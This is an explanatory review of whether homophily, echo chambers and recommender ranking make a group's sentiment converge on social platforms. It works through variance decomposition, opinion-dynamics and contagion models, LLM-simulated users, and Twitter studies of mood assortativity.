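# Homophily, echo chambers and recommender algorithms as causes of sentiment convergence within groups on social platforms

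## What sentiment convergence is and what could cause it

Sentiment convergence is the process by which members of a group come to write in a more similar emotional tone. On social platforms, people tend to connect with others like themselves, they read posts that resemble their own, and algorithms choose much of what they read based on what they reacted to before. Each of these could make a group's tone more uniform, but it is hard to show that any of them does, partly because several different patterns can look like convergence.

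This example follows five members of an invented online gardening group. Each week, software gives each member one score for all their posts, from 0 (wholly negative) to 10 (wholly positive). Here are three things that might happen over six weeks. The last needs another group of five for comparison.

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 3 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 |
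| Synchrony | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
| Wider gap: gardeners | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Wider gap: other group | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |

Within-group convergence means that members' sentiment scores become less spread out over time. In a gardening group, for example, the average might stay at 5 while the gloomiest and sunniest members move towards it. Synchrony means that members' scores rise and fall together, as they might during a wet spring. If everyone's score changes by the same amount each week, any two members' scores correlate perfectly, yet the gloomiest member stays six points below the sunniest. A widening between-group gap means that the averages of two groups move apart, for example to 6 and 4, which can happen without the members of either group becoming more alike.

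Psychologists who study teams make much the same distinction. *Opening the Black Box*, a paper on statistical methods for group processes, separates a group's trajectory from how much its members resemble each other. The distinction also mattered in *Broadcast ritual dynamics among US Catholics during the 2025 papal conclave*, because a spike in enthusiasm might have been only a general rise in good feeling. The researchers sorted participants' reports into four-hour bins and measured how far each report was from its bin's average. Those distances shrink if people converge, but stay the same if everyone's enthusiasm rises by the same amount.

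### Within-group and between-group variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes the distinction exact. A member's distance from the overall average is the sum of two parts: the member's distance from the average of their own group, and that group average's distance from the overall one. Square the sum and average it over everybody. The cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero, and what remains is

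total variance = within-group variance (W) + between-group variance (B).

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, B / (B + W). It is 0 when knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their tone, and 1 when everyone in a group has the same score.

The intraclass correlation can rise without any convergence within groups. In week 1 of the gardeners example, both groups average 5, so B is 0, W is 4 and the intraclass correlation is 0. By week 6 each group's average is one point from the overall average, so B is 1, while W is still 4. The intraclass correlation has risen to 0.2, although no two members of a group have become more alike. Conversely, if W and B both halve, the intraclass correlation stays the same even though every group may have converged.

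*Team‐level identification predicts perceived and actual team performance* found a pattern close to the gardeners' case when it tracked how strongly members of sports teams identified with their team. Differences between teams appeared to grow over time. Differences within teams stayed flat, and a statistical model that held them equal at every time point fitted the data about as well as one that let them vary (p = 0.82). Baurne, in *Statistical Aspects of Group Dynamics*, lists conflating variance components as a common pitfall in research on how teams reach a shared view. *The Emergence of Group Potency and Its Implications for Team Effectiveness* adds that researchers have mostly used intraclass correlations as snapshots of agreement, which leaves out how the agreement came about. A claim about convergence should therefore rest on how W changes over time.

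### How software scores tone

Sentiment here means the positive or negative tone of a text, as scored by software or human raters. Averaging the scores for a user or a group over each day or week gives a sentiment time series.

The oldest automatic method counts how often words from expert-compiled lists of positive and negative words occur in a post. This takes little computing power and anyone can inspect it, but a simple count scores "I am not happy" as positive. Another method is to train a classifier on labeled example texts until it reproduces their labels, then run it on new posts. Researchers can also skip this training and instruct a large language model to label posts, perhaps giving it a few worked examples.

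Newer methods of classifying sentiment are not always more accurate. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) found that language models of that year matched the majority label on roughly 81 to 89% of posts from online health communities. Adding examples drawn from experts raised agreement for one model, GPT-4.1, from 83 to 86%. But *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that classifiers trained for the task were better than prompted language models at sorting Turkish posts into positive, negative and neutral.

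All of these methods score what people write, which is not the same as what they feel. Members of a support forum may write warmly because the forum expects warmth. In four studies, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…?*, asked young adults throughout the day how they felt. Their answers did not predict the emotion words in their Facebook posts, nor did those words predict their answers. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, so word counting explains some of the mismatch, but not all of it. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small randomized trial of an AI platform that teaches mindfulness, the language of the platform's users became more positive than that of people who used a general chatbot, but the two groups' own mood ratings did not differ significantly.

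The tone of posts tracks reported mood much more closely for whole communities. Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, collected 268,128 mood reports from readers of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* over 20 days and compared them with the tone of 452,013 posts in the paper's forum. The daily averages correlated at 0.93. A preregistered replication with Austrian Twitter posts found a correlation of 0.63.

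That 0.93 applies to a community's average, where thousands of individual errors cancel out, so it should not reassure anyone who studies convergence. Convergence concerns the differences between members, which are calculated from scores for single people. Pellert and colleagues note that earlier work found only low to moderate correlations between such scores and emotion questionnaires. If W falls in a set of posts, people are writing more alike, but text alone does not show whether they also feel more alike.

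### Homophily and echo chambers

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form and keep ties with each other. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton used the term in a 1954 study of friendship. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review, found the pattern in marriage, friendship, work, advice and acquaintance. In the United States it was strongest for race and ethnicity. In one national survey, only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would produce. Ties between unlike people also dissolve faster, so homophily affects which ties last as well as which ones form.

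Some of this similarity can arise without any preference for similar people. If 80% of a platform's users write cheerfully, a cheerful user who follows accounts at random will still see mostly cheerful posts. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they use the term inbreeding homophily for similarity beyond what the pool of available people would produce. Even this excess doesn't prove that people chose similar others, because they meet through workplaces, schools and clubs where people are already sorted. Two users who seem to have connected because they write in a similar tone may have connected because they are similar in age or occupation.

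An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and those views are reinforced. Homophily can bring like-minded people together, but showing that their views are reinforced takes separate evidence. The definition refers only to views, and agreement in opinion is weak evidence of agreement in tone. A forum whose members all vote the same way may include both cheerful and bitter people for years.

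### How a platform builds a feed

Homophily determines whom a user follows, but on most large platforms no longer what the user reads. The Knight First Amendment Institute compared the feeds of five major platforms and described the same three stages in each: the system selects candidate posts, ranks them, and assembles them into a feed. The ranking algorithm is the part that chooses and orders the posts.

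X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest case to follow because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. When a user opens the main timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts using models of the user's interests and interactions. Other models predict how the user will engage with each post. Filters remove posts that are old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and the last stage adds advertisements. The published code shows these main steps, but the audit also found 13 points where the running system depends on models, lists or settings that X did not release.

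The ranking step scores each post with a weighted sum. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k and wₖ is the weight the platform attaches to that action. In X's 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a cheerful post has a 30% chance of a like, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply. It scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.305. An angry post with chances of 5%, 1% and 3% scores 0.025 + 0.01 + 0.405 = 0.44 and ranks higher, although far fewer readers would like it. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, the cheerful post would rank higher, scoring 0.22 to the angry post's 0.185.

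Tone is not part of that sum, so it affects ranking only as far as it correlates with clicks and replies. Platforms rank by those responses because every post shown gives immediate feedback on whether the user engaged with it. Advertising revenue and user satisfaction are harder to trace back to the choice of a single post, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. The feedback then shapes which posts the user sees next. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, the current model uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to predict their response to each new post. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports count against a post.

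Engagement-based ranking is usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting what the user will engage with. A user who switches to a chronological feed avoids this ranking but still follows the same homophilous set of accounts.

### Candidate causes

Suppose, then, that the spread of sentiment in some online group really does seem to be falling. There are at least seven explanations.

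- Selection: users follow people whose tone already matches theirs and drop the others. Clusters of connected users become more uniform although nobody writes any differently.
- Emotional contagion: one person's emotion, or expression of emotion, changes because of another's. If the influence runs in every direction within a group, members may drift towards a common level.
- Rewards for fitting in: posts in the group's usual tone earn more likes and replies, so members write more of them. American politicians, the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, learned to be less civil because incivility drew attention, which shows that rewards can change tone but not that they favour conformity.
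- Ranking: the algorithm shows members similar posts, and their own writing follows. It could just as well push them apart, since it learns from each user separately.
- Common shocks: an outside event moves many people at once, usually producing synchrony. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, cite a 40% rise in expressed sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant.
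- Turnover: people join, leave or fall silent. If the gardeners who scored 2 and 8 stop posting, the variance drops from 4 to 0.67 and the other three have not changed at all, which is why careful studies follow a fixed cohort, the same set of users throughout.
- Measurement artefacts: the scores change while the writing does not, for instance because a researcher switches software, or because the tool reads some people less well than others, as Smirnov and colleagues found for men.

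Only contagion, rewards and ranking match what people usually mean when they say that a platform makes its users sound alike. Sociologists had trouble separating the causes of similarity long before platforms existed. McPherson and colleagues recount that, around the middle of the twentieth century, many researchers took adolescents' resemblance to their friends as evidence of peer influence. Data from a single point in time cannot establish influence, because friends may have been alike before they met. Later, occasional studies that followed the same people over time began to separate selection from influence and from attrition.

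### Affective polarization as a stand-in

Much research on social platforms does not measure the spread of sentiment. A common substitute is affective polarization, which is a person's warmth towards their own political side minus their warmth towards the other, with each usually rated from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the rival party 30 scores 50.

Affective polarization is plausibly linked to tone, since people who come to loathe the other side may well write about it more bitterly. But surveys measure it by asking people how they feel about their own side and the other side, and most posts are about neither. It also compares two feelings within one person, whereas convergence compares different people. A member who rates their own side 90 and the other side 50 has the same affective polarization, 40, as a member who rates them 50 and 10, though the first is far warmer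 towards both. Studies also generally report the average, which can change while the spread within a group stays the same, as it would if every member's score fell from 50 to 30. An experiment in which a new feed lowers affective polarization is therefore good evidence that feeds can change how people feel about their opponents, but it doesn't show whether members of the same group have become more alike in tone.

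## Models of clustering, influence and ranking

The candidate causes of convergence all act together on a live platform, but a researcher can switch them on one at a time in a mathematical model. The researcher writes a rule for how each simulated person, or agent, reacts to others, applies it repeatedly, and observes how the group changes. Most of these models describe opinions. Their arithmetic works equally well on tone scores, except that moods fade much faster than opinions.

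### Averaging, anchors and narrow attention

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people average. Each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everybody's current opinions, their own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t).

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and never change. For example, three users start with scores of 2, 5 and 8, and each gives half the weight to their own score and a quarter to each of the others. Their scores are 4.25, 5 and 5.75 after one round and 4.81, 5 and 5.19 after two, and all three approach 5 as the rounds continue.

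Opinions can converge with very little contact between groups. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows that a group reaches consensus from any starting point if every two members give some weight to the same person's opinion, either directly or, after enough rounds, through others. Homophily slows this convergence, but only complete separation prevents it. If two equal groups give 90% of their weight to their own group's average and 10% to the other's, the gap between the averages shrinks by a fifth each round, toward zero.

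In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson complained that nearly every model ended in universal agreement, though real communities don't behave this way. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two opposed camps that studies of divided communities had found. Hegselmann and Krause quote him and go through several answers.

People who become set in their ways may fail to reach agreement, depending on how fast their stubbornness sets in. If one person never changes their opinion and another gives that opinion a weight of 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, the second person pays less attention each round but still ends up agreeing completely. If the weight is 1/t² instead, the second person moves only half the distance toward the first person's opinion.

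Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, gave people an anchor instead. In their model, each person mixes the weighted average of others' opinions with the opinion they started from:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)],

where gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how firmly person i holds on to that starting opinion. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The person at 75 ignores everyone else, so under pure averaging all four would end at 75. The anchors hold the first two back at 60. With anchors, people generally reach consensus only if those who have one agreed to begin with. Everyone else converges part of the way and stays there, which is a more believable picture of an online group than perfect unanimity.

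Disagreement can also last because people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own. Modellers call this bounded confidence. Two teams independently presented versions of it in 2000, according to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007). In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own. In the version by Deffuant and colleagues, people meet in pairs and adjust their opinions only if those opinions are already close enough.

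Suppose six users have scores of 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and in each round they all move to the average of the scores within 2 points of their own, including their own. After one round, three users score 2 and three score 8, and they stay there. This matches the popular idea of an echo chamber, since within-group variance is zero and the groups are still 6 points apart. But if the limit is 4 points, the users at 3 and 7 influence each other, and within five rounds all six score 5. The lasting split also depends on a hard cut-off. If users gave even a small, steady weight to distant posts, they would eventually converge with everyone else, as in DeGroot's model.

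In *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers*, Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019) modeled influence and unfriending together. They found that even minimal amounts of each quickly split the network into separate, homogeneous communities, and they report that this pattern is consistent with Twitter data.

### When emotions spread

*An Agent-Based Model of Collective Emotions in Online Communities* (Schweitzer and Garcia, 2010) presents a model based on the fact that emotions return to neutral quickly. Each agent has a valence, which is how positive or negative they feel, and an arousal, which is how strongly the emotion prompts them to act. Both drift back to zero unless something provokes them. When an agent's arousal passes a personal threshold, the agent posts a message that reveals only whether the feeling is good or bad, and the arousal resets to zero.

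Agents in this model post to a common pool that they all read, as on an open forum, and older posts gradually lose their effect. The model has no follower network or ranking. Reading the pool raises an agent's arousal and amplifies its existing valence, so agents respond to posts that match their own mood, whether happy or unhappy.

Leaving chance aside, valence v changes at the rate

−γv + c(b₁v + b₃v³),

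where c is the amount of matching emotional content in the pool, γ is how fast feelings fade, b₁ is the strength of the amplification and b₃ is a negative number that stops feelings from growing without limit. When c is below γ/b₁, fading wins and everyone returns to neutral. Above that point, neutral is no longer stable and agents settle into either a positive or a negative state. Schweitzer and Garcia set γ at 0.8 and b₁ at 1, which puts the switch at c = 0.8. They simulated 1,000 agents on each side of it. At c = 0.25 the valences formed a single peak around neutral, and at 17.5 they formed two, close to −1 and +1.

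A burst of shared emotion can therefore make a group's members less alike. In the simulations, agents became emotional at about the same time because they all read the same pool, but they split into a positive and a negative camp. The forum's average sentiment might barely move, since the two camps would partly cancel out.

How the burst ends depends on how arousal feeds back on itself. If this feedback levels off as arousal rises, there is one outbreak, after which agents never post again. If it grows faster than arousal does, the outbreaks return in waves, which Schweitzer and Garcia consider more realistic for internet users. Because researchers can score only the text that agents post, they would see agents dropping out as turnover rather than as people calming down.

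The two camps follow from the assumption that people respond to emotions like their own. Schweitzer and Garcia also described an alternative in which everyone responds to whichever emotion is more common in the pool, which would presumably move most people to the same side. They found little in psychology to help choose between the two assumptions, and did not compare their results with data.

### A worked illustration

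The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates from any platform. It applies Friedkin and Johnsen's anchors to tone, in two groups of equal size. Everyone has a baseline, which is the tone they would write in if nobody influenced them. What they read pulls them away from it with a strength λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

settled sentiment = (1 − λ) × own baseline + λ × average tone seen.

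A share h of what each person sees comes from their own group and the rest from the other group, so h represents homophily. Everyone in a group sees the same average.

Two members of one group see the same average, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, and the difference between their scores is (1 − λ) times the difference between their baselines. Variance depends on squared differences, so within-group variance settles at (1 − λ)² times its baseline value, or 0.64 times when λ = 0.2. Gardeners with baselines of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 would settle at 2.6, 4.2, 5, 5.8 and 7.4 if both groups averaged 5. The formula does not include the share h, so members become as similar in a fully mixed network as in a strongly clustered one.

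Clustering does affect the gap between the groups. If the settled gap is G, the averages that the two groups see differ by (2h − 1)G. So G must equal (1 − λ) times the baseline gap plus λ(2h − 1)G, which gives

G = baseline gap × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(2h − 1)).

With λ = 0.2, the gap settles at 0.80 of its baseline value when h is 0.5 and at 0.95 when h is 0.9. Even complete separation (h = 1) would only keep the gap at its baseline, so clustering here mainly preserves an existing difference.

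A higher h also raises the intraclass correlation. Each group's average lies half the gap G from the overall average, so the between-group variance is G²/4. If the baseline gap and the baseline within-group variance are both 1, the intraclass correlation starts at 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. It stays at 0.20 when h is 0.5 and rises to 0.26 when h is 0.9. Within-group variance is 0.64 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the wider gap at the higher h.

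People don't reach their settled tone overnight. Let each week's sentiment be ρ (rho) times last week's plus (1 − ρ) times the value that the rule above gives. If everyone starts at their baseline, the spread within a group after t weeks, measured as a standard deviation, is

(1 − λ) + λρᵗ

times its starting value. It falls quickly at first and then levels off at a floor of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the spread is 0.96 of its starting value after one week, 0.88 after four and 0.81 after twelve. A researcher who began collecting posts in week 12 would see a nearly flat line and could easily conclude that nothing on the platform makes people more alike, when in fact most of the convergence was already over. Observations from when people join, or from when their feed changes, are far more informative.

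If a ranking algorithm fills a share θ (theta) of each person's feed with posts that match their own baseline, those posts don't pull them away from it, so the settled spread becomes 1 − λ(1 − θ) times its baseline value. In the table, λ is 0.2.

| Feed | Within-group variance | Gap between groups | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mixed, h = 0.5, no matching | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
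| Clustered, h = 0.9, no matching | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Mixed, h = 0.5, half matched to the person | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Clustered, h = 0.9, half matched to the person | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Wholly matched to the person | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Personalization of this kind weakens convergence, because a gloomy gardener who sees mostly gloomy posts is not pushed to become more cheerful. An algorithm could instead fill half of every feed with the same popular posts. If 90% of the rest came from the reader's own group, within-group variance would still be 0.64, but the gap between the groups would be 0.87 instead of 0.95. If the popular posts were angry, both groups' averages would also fall.

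The model gives the same result whether users deliberately follow accounts that match their own tone or an algorithm does the matching for them. A sentiment series alone also cannot distinguish weak influence from strong influence whose effect personalization has reduced. For example, λ = 0.1 with no matching gives exactly the same numbers as λ = 0.2 with half the feed matched. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know what people saw or change it in an experiment.

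### Recommendation algorithms in the loop

A real recommender has to infer each user's baseline from their responses to what it showed earlier. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) models this loop for product recommendations. Each user has a profile of leanings across product categories. The system favours items that fit the profile, users tend to respond well to these items, and the profile then moves towards the ones they liked.

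In simulations that started from 7,375 users of the review site Ciao, each user's recommendations became less varied while the profiles of socially connected users generally became more similar, probably because everyone's recommendations come from the same stock of items. Tang and colleagues prove that two users who both lean strongly towards one category become more similar, and continue to do so if that category has the most items. They call the outcome inevitable, but the proof depends on that shared leaning and concerns tastes, not tone. The result is still a counterexample to the worked illustration, because it shows that each person's feed can narrow while people become more similar to each other.

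A recommender's effect also depends on whether it selects posts by their content or by their writers' network connections. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, compared the two in a bounded confidence model with 500 users, whose opinions run from −1 to 1 and who each follow about 15 others. In every round, users read posts from the accounts they follow plus up to 10 recommended posts, ignore any that differ from their own opinion by 0.45 or more, and move towards the average of the rest. Occasionally, they unfollow an account they disagree with and instead follow someone whose recommended post they agree with. Content-based recommendation picks the posts closest to the user's opinion. Link-based recommendation picks recent posts by people who share the most neighbours with the user, and a third version picks posts at random.

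The populations ended either in consensus or in separate camps. Zhao and colleagues calculated the forces acting on opinions for several typical states of the network and found them nearly the same under all three algorithms. The choice of algorithm mostly changed how the populations reached their final state. When users changed their opinions and their ties at similar speeds, content-based recommendation tended to sort the network into like-minded clusters before opinions had moved far apart, while link-based recommendation more often let opinions split first. In some runs where influence was much faster than rewiring, content-based recommendation instead favoured an early split in opinion.

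Whether users change their ties or their tone first would affect what someone tracking sentiment sees. If ties change first, members of each cluster have similar sentiment scores as soon as the clusters begin to form, although few of them have changed how they write. If tone changes first, individual users' scores move while their networks are still mixed.

Populations that sorted their ties first almost always ended in consensus without reposts, but a significant proportion ended in separate camps when reposts were included. A repost can expose readers to an opinion that clashes with their own even when the opinion of the account that shared it does not, and in these runs reposting raised the number of dropped and replaced ties by 34%. These results assume that users have no anchors and share the same sharp limit on which opinions can influence them. Without anchors, nothing in the model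 stops members of a close cluster from ending up with identical opinions.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, looked only at suggestions of whom to connect with. Their model has 100 users, each holding one of two opinions. At each step, one user either copies the opinion of a random neighbour or replaces a link with a new one to someone who agrees with them. That person can be anyone in the network in one version of the model, but must be a friend of a friend in the other, as in the "people you may know" suggestions on Facebook or LinkedIn.

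When users rewired often enough, free choice split the network into two large camps, while friend-of-a-friend links broke it into many small ones and left some users with no connections. This fragmentation was strongest in networks that were already clustered, where the most common fragment held about 8% of users. According to the paper's results, friend-of-a-friend links also left the two opinions more evenly divided than free choice did, though one sentence in the conclusion states the opposite.

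Homophily is built into both versions, since users in the main simulations link only to people who agree with them. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of a short list of candidates. Because there are only two opinions, every fragment that counts as an echo chamber is uniform by definition, so the model cannot represent the partial convergence that sentiment scores would detect.

### Echo chambers without personalization

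Törnberg (2026), in *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, used a model with neither influence nor recommendation. He adapted the economist Thomas Schelling's classic model, in which neighbourhoods segregate even though residents would tolerate living among many people unlike themselves. In Törnberg's version, 2,000 users start out spread at random over 20 online communities. Each user has one of two opinions and never changes it. From time to time, a user meets 10 random members of their community and, if too few share their opinion, moves to another community without knowing who is there.

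Near-total segregation appeared once users left whenever one or none of the 10 people they met agreed with them. In Schelling's model, it appears only when residents want about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves. The tipping point is abrupt because a small change in the rule makes leaving much more likely. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of the 10 agree is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at most one agrees is 11 in 1,024. Over 50 such meetings, a user who leaves only when nobody agrees has about a 5% chance of leaving, compared with 42% for a user who also leaves when just one person agrees. Each departure makes the remaining minority smaller and therefore more likely to leave.

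Törnberg then added a filter that ensured that some of the people each user met agreed with them. Users who met more like-minded people had less reason to leave, so communities stayed mixed and segregation fell sharply. Personalization preserves differences in this model by keeping people from leaving, whereas in the worked illustration it does so by weakening influence.

To check the exit rule, Törnberg analysed comments posted in the Reddit forum r/MensRights between 2008 and 2015. Of the users whose language was closest to the forum's average in a given month, 13.5% stopped posting for at least the next six months, compared with 20.0% of those whose language was furthest from it. This fits the rule but does not establish it, because unusual language may reflect a different topic rather than a different view, and people who write unusually may be less committed to any forum.

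His title also slightly overstates the model, because users who leave when almost nobody agrees with them do have a preference about their company, if a weak one. For sentiment, the important assumption is that opinions never change, so every community can become uniform without any user's score moving. If real groups worked this way, within-group variance would fall steadily when measured among whoever was posting at the time, but would stay flat in a fixed cohort.

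### Language models as simulated users

Formulas like these leave out what posts say. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) replaced them with a large language model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 500 users with personas drawn from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news items, reposted one another's posts and followed one another. Each timeline had five posts from accounts the user followed and five from accounts the user didn't follow. The system chose the second five by how often others had reposted them.

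The users sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E-I index, which subtracts the share of ties within groups from the share between them, so −1 means every tie stays within a group. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92% of ties joined users on the same political side. Two other language models produced the same overall pattern.

They then tried six changes to the platform, in deliberately extreme form. Showing the strangers' posts in chronological order made attention much more equal but did not reduce partisan sorting, and it strengthened the link between extreme partisanship and popularity. Favouring posts that software had rated as empathetic or well reasoned reduced sorting the most, moving the index to −0.74, but about 87% of ties were still between users on the same side. Showing users more posts from the other party changed little, because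 they kept engaging mostly with posts from their own.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that partisan sorting can arise without recommendation algorithms. Their baseline doesn't quite support this conclusion, because half of every timeline consists of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The chronological version is closer to a fair test, but unlike the chronological feeds on real platforms, it also shows posts from accounts that users don't follow. The experiment does suggest that sorting occurs without personalized ranking, since the system doesn't tailor the popular posts to individual users.

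A bigger doubt is whether language models behave like people. A model told to play a Republican may act out a stereotype and follow other Republicans more faithfully than a real voter would. Veider and colleagues argue that hidden biases from training make such models poorly suited to isolating the causes of opinion change. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge the bias problem and describe their findings as a starting point.

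One remedy is to compare simulated users with real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users real posts from X and tested three ways of increasing their exposure to verified news. Moving news up the feed raised engagement with it the most. Another method, adding news posts to the feed, had effects in the same direction as in a comparable study with human participants, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This result is encouraging for simulations of what people click on, but it is not yet evidence that simulated users pick up each other's tone as people do.

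### From a model to a platform

A model can prove that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. Törnberg's simulation shows that echo chambers don't require personalized feeds, and the worked illustration shows that clustering doesn't have to make a group's members more alike. Models also reveal effects that intuition misses, such as a filter that keeps communities mixed.

These models can't show how strong a mechanism is on any actual platform. The algebra doesn't determine whether λ is 0.2 or 0.002, and at 0.002 within-group variance would fall by only 0.4%, far too little to notice in noisy scores. Veider and colleagues did not calibrate their model to data, and Zhao and colleagues say that the absolute values of their measures mean less than comparisons between events on one platform.

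Reproducing the clusters that researchers find online is also not enough to show that a model's explanation is correct, because models with different mechanisms produce them. Sasahara and colleagues produced clusters through influence and unfriending, Törnberg through people leaving, and Larooij and Törnberg through a language model's decisions about whom to follow. Of these explanations, only influence predicts that individual users who stay in a group will gradually change how they write.

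## Network studies: clustering by mood and opinion

In most of the models above, connected people end up resembling each other. To find out whether real users do, researchers collect a platform's ties, score each user's posts for tone and calculate assortativity, the correlation between connected users' scores. It is 1 if connected users always have the same score and 0 if ties are unrelated to tone.

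Assortativity is closely related to the intraclass correlation. The two are nearly equal in a network of large groups of equal size whose members connect at random within their own group and never outside it. Either can rise without any convergence, as the intraclass correlation did in the gardeners' example.

### Mood across ties

In *Happiness is assortative in online social networks* (2011), Bollen, Gonçalves and colleagues measured assortativity on Twitter, using 129 million tweets from November 2008 to May 2009. Following someone on Twitter can be impersonal, as when the person is a celebrity, so they counted a tie only when two users followed each other. They also dropped anyone who posted less than once a day, which left a connected network of 102,009 users and more than two million ties. Each user's score was (P − N)/(P + N), where P and N are the numbers of their tweets that contained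 positive and negative words from a list of about 7,600. Someone with 60 positive and 40 negative tweets would score 0.2.

The correlation between connected users was 0.44, and the correlation between a user and the average of all their friends was 0.69. Bollen and colleagues suggest that users closely resemble just a few good friends, whose scores affect the average. Pairs with many friends in common were more alike, which fits this explanation. But averaging alone could explain most of the gap, because it evens out differences between individual friends. If a user had 46 friends, the mean for this network, and the correlation between any two of these 47 people were 0.44, the user's correlation with the friends' average would be about 0.66.

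A null model helps in judging such numbers because it shows what the result would be if tone were unrelated to ties. Bollen and colleagues relied on significance tests instead, but in a sample this large even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant.

Bliss, Kloumann and colleagues (2011), in *Twitter reciprocal reply networks exhibit assortativity with respect to happiness*, built a null model and used a stricter definition of a tie, connecting two users in a given week only if each had replied to the other that week. Their 25 weekly networks, from September 2008 to February 2009, had between 78,000 and 215,000 users. To measure tone, they had people rate about 10,000 common words from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). A user's score was the average rating of the words they wrote that week, excluding words rated close to neutral.

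Connected users had similar scores in every week, and the similarity was weaker but still present between users two and three links apart. As a null model, Bliss and colleagues kept one week's network unchanged and shuffled the scores among its users 100 times, which reduced the correlation to almost zero. They plot their coefficients without listing them, and describe them as smaller than the 2011 follower-network result. One likely reason is that a week of tweets gives a much noisier score than six months of tweets, and noise pulls correlations towards zero.

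Shuffling rules out the shape of the network as an explanation, but not other things connected users share. Two people who spend a week discussing a funeral will both score low. Bliss and colleagues checked whether connected users simply used the same words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.27, against 0.17 when they reassigned the words at random. They concluded that similar vocabulary did not explain the result. That conclusion seems a little hasty, since the overlap was about 60% higher than chance and people who reply to each other tend to be talking about the same thing.

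Language differences could also make users appear to cluster by mood. Bliss and colleagues dropped the word "die" from one analysis because it is also a common German word. The 2011 follower study used an English word list and describes no step for removing other languages. If users who tweet in German mostly follow one another, and the software misreads their tweets in the same way, they will look like a cluster of people with similar moods. The scores in that study did form two peaks, which Bollen and colleagues thought might reflect cultural differences in how openly people express emotion.

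A third study, *The happiness paradox* (Bollen, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2016), tested whether users are less happy than their friends. It covered 39,110 Twitter users with at least 15 mutual friends each, and scored up to 3,200 of each user's latest tweets from −1 to 1. The researchers found that 58.5% of users scored below their friends' average, compared with 50.1% when the scores were reshuffled. Popular users, who appear in many people's friend lists, were slightly happier (a correlation of 0.11).

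The 58.5% figure measures a difference between users and their friends, so the reshuffling doesn't test for clustering. Bollen and colleagues give no single assortativity coefficient, but they report that users fell into two clusters, happy people with happy friends and unhappy people with unhappy friends. The line relating users' scores to their friends' had a slope of 0.94 in the unhappy cluster and 0.45 in the happy one. They suggest that unhappy users are more strongly affected by their friends' mood, but the slopes are equally consistent with unhappy users being more selective about whom they befriend.

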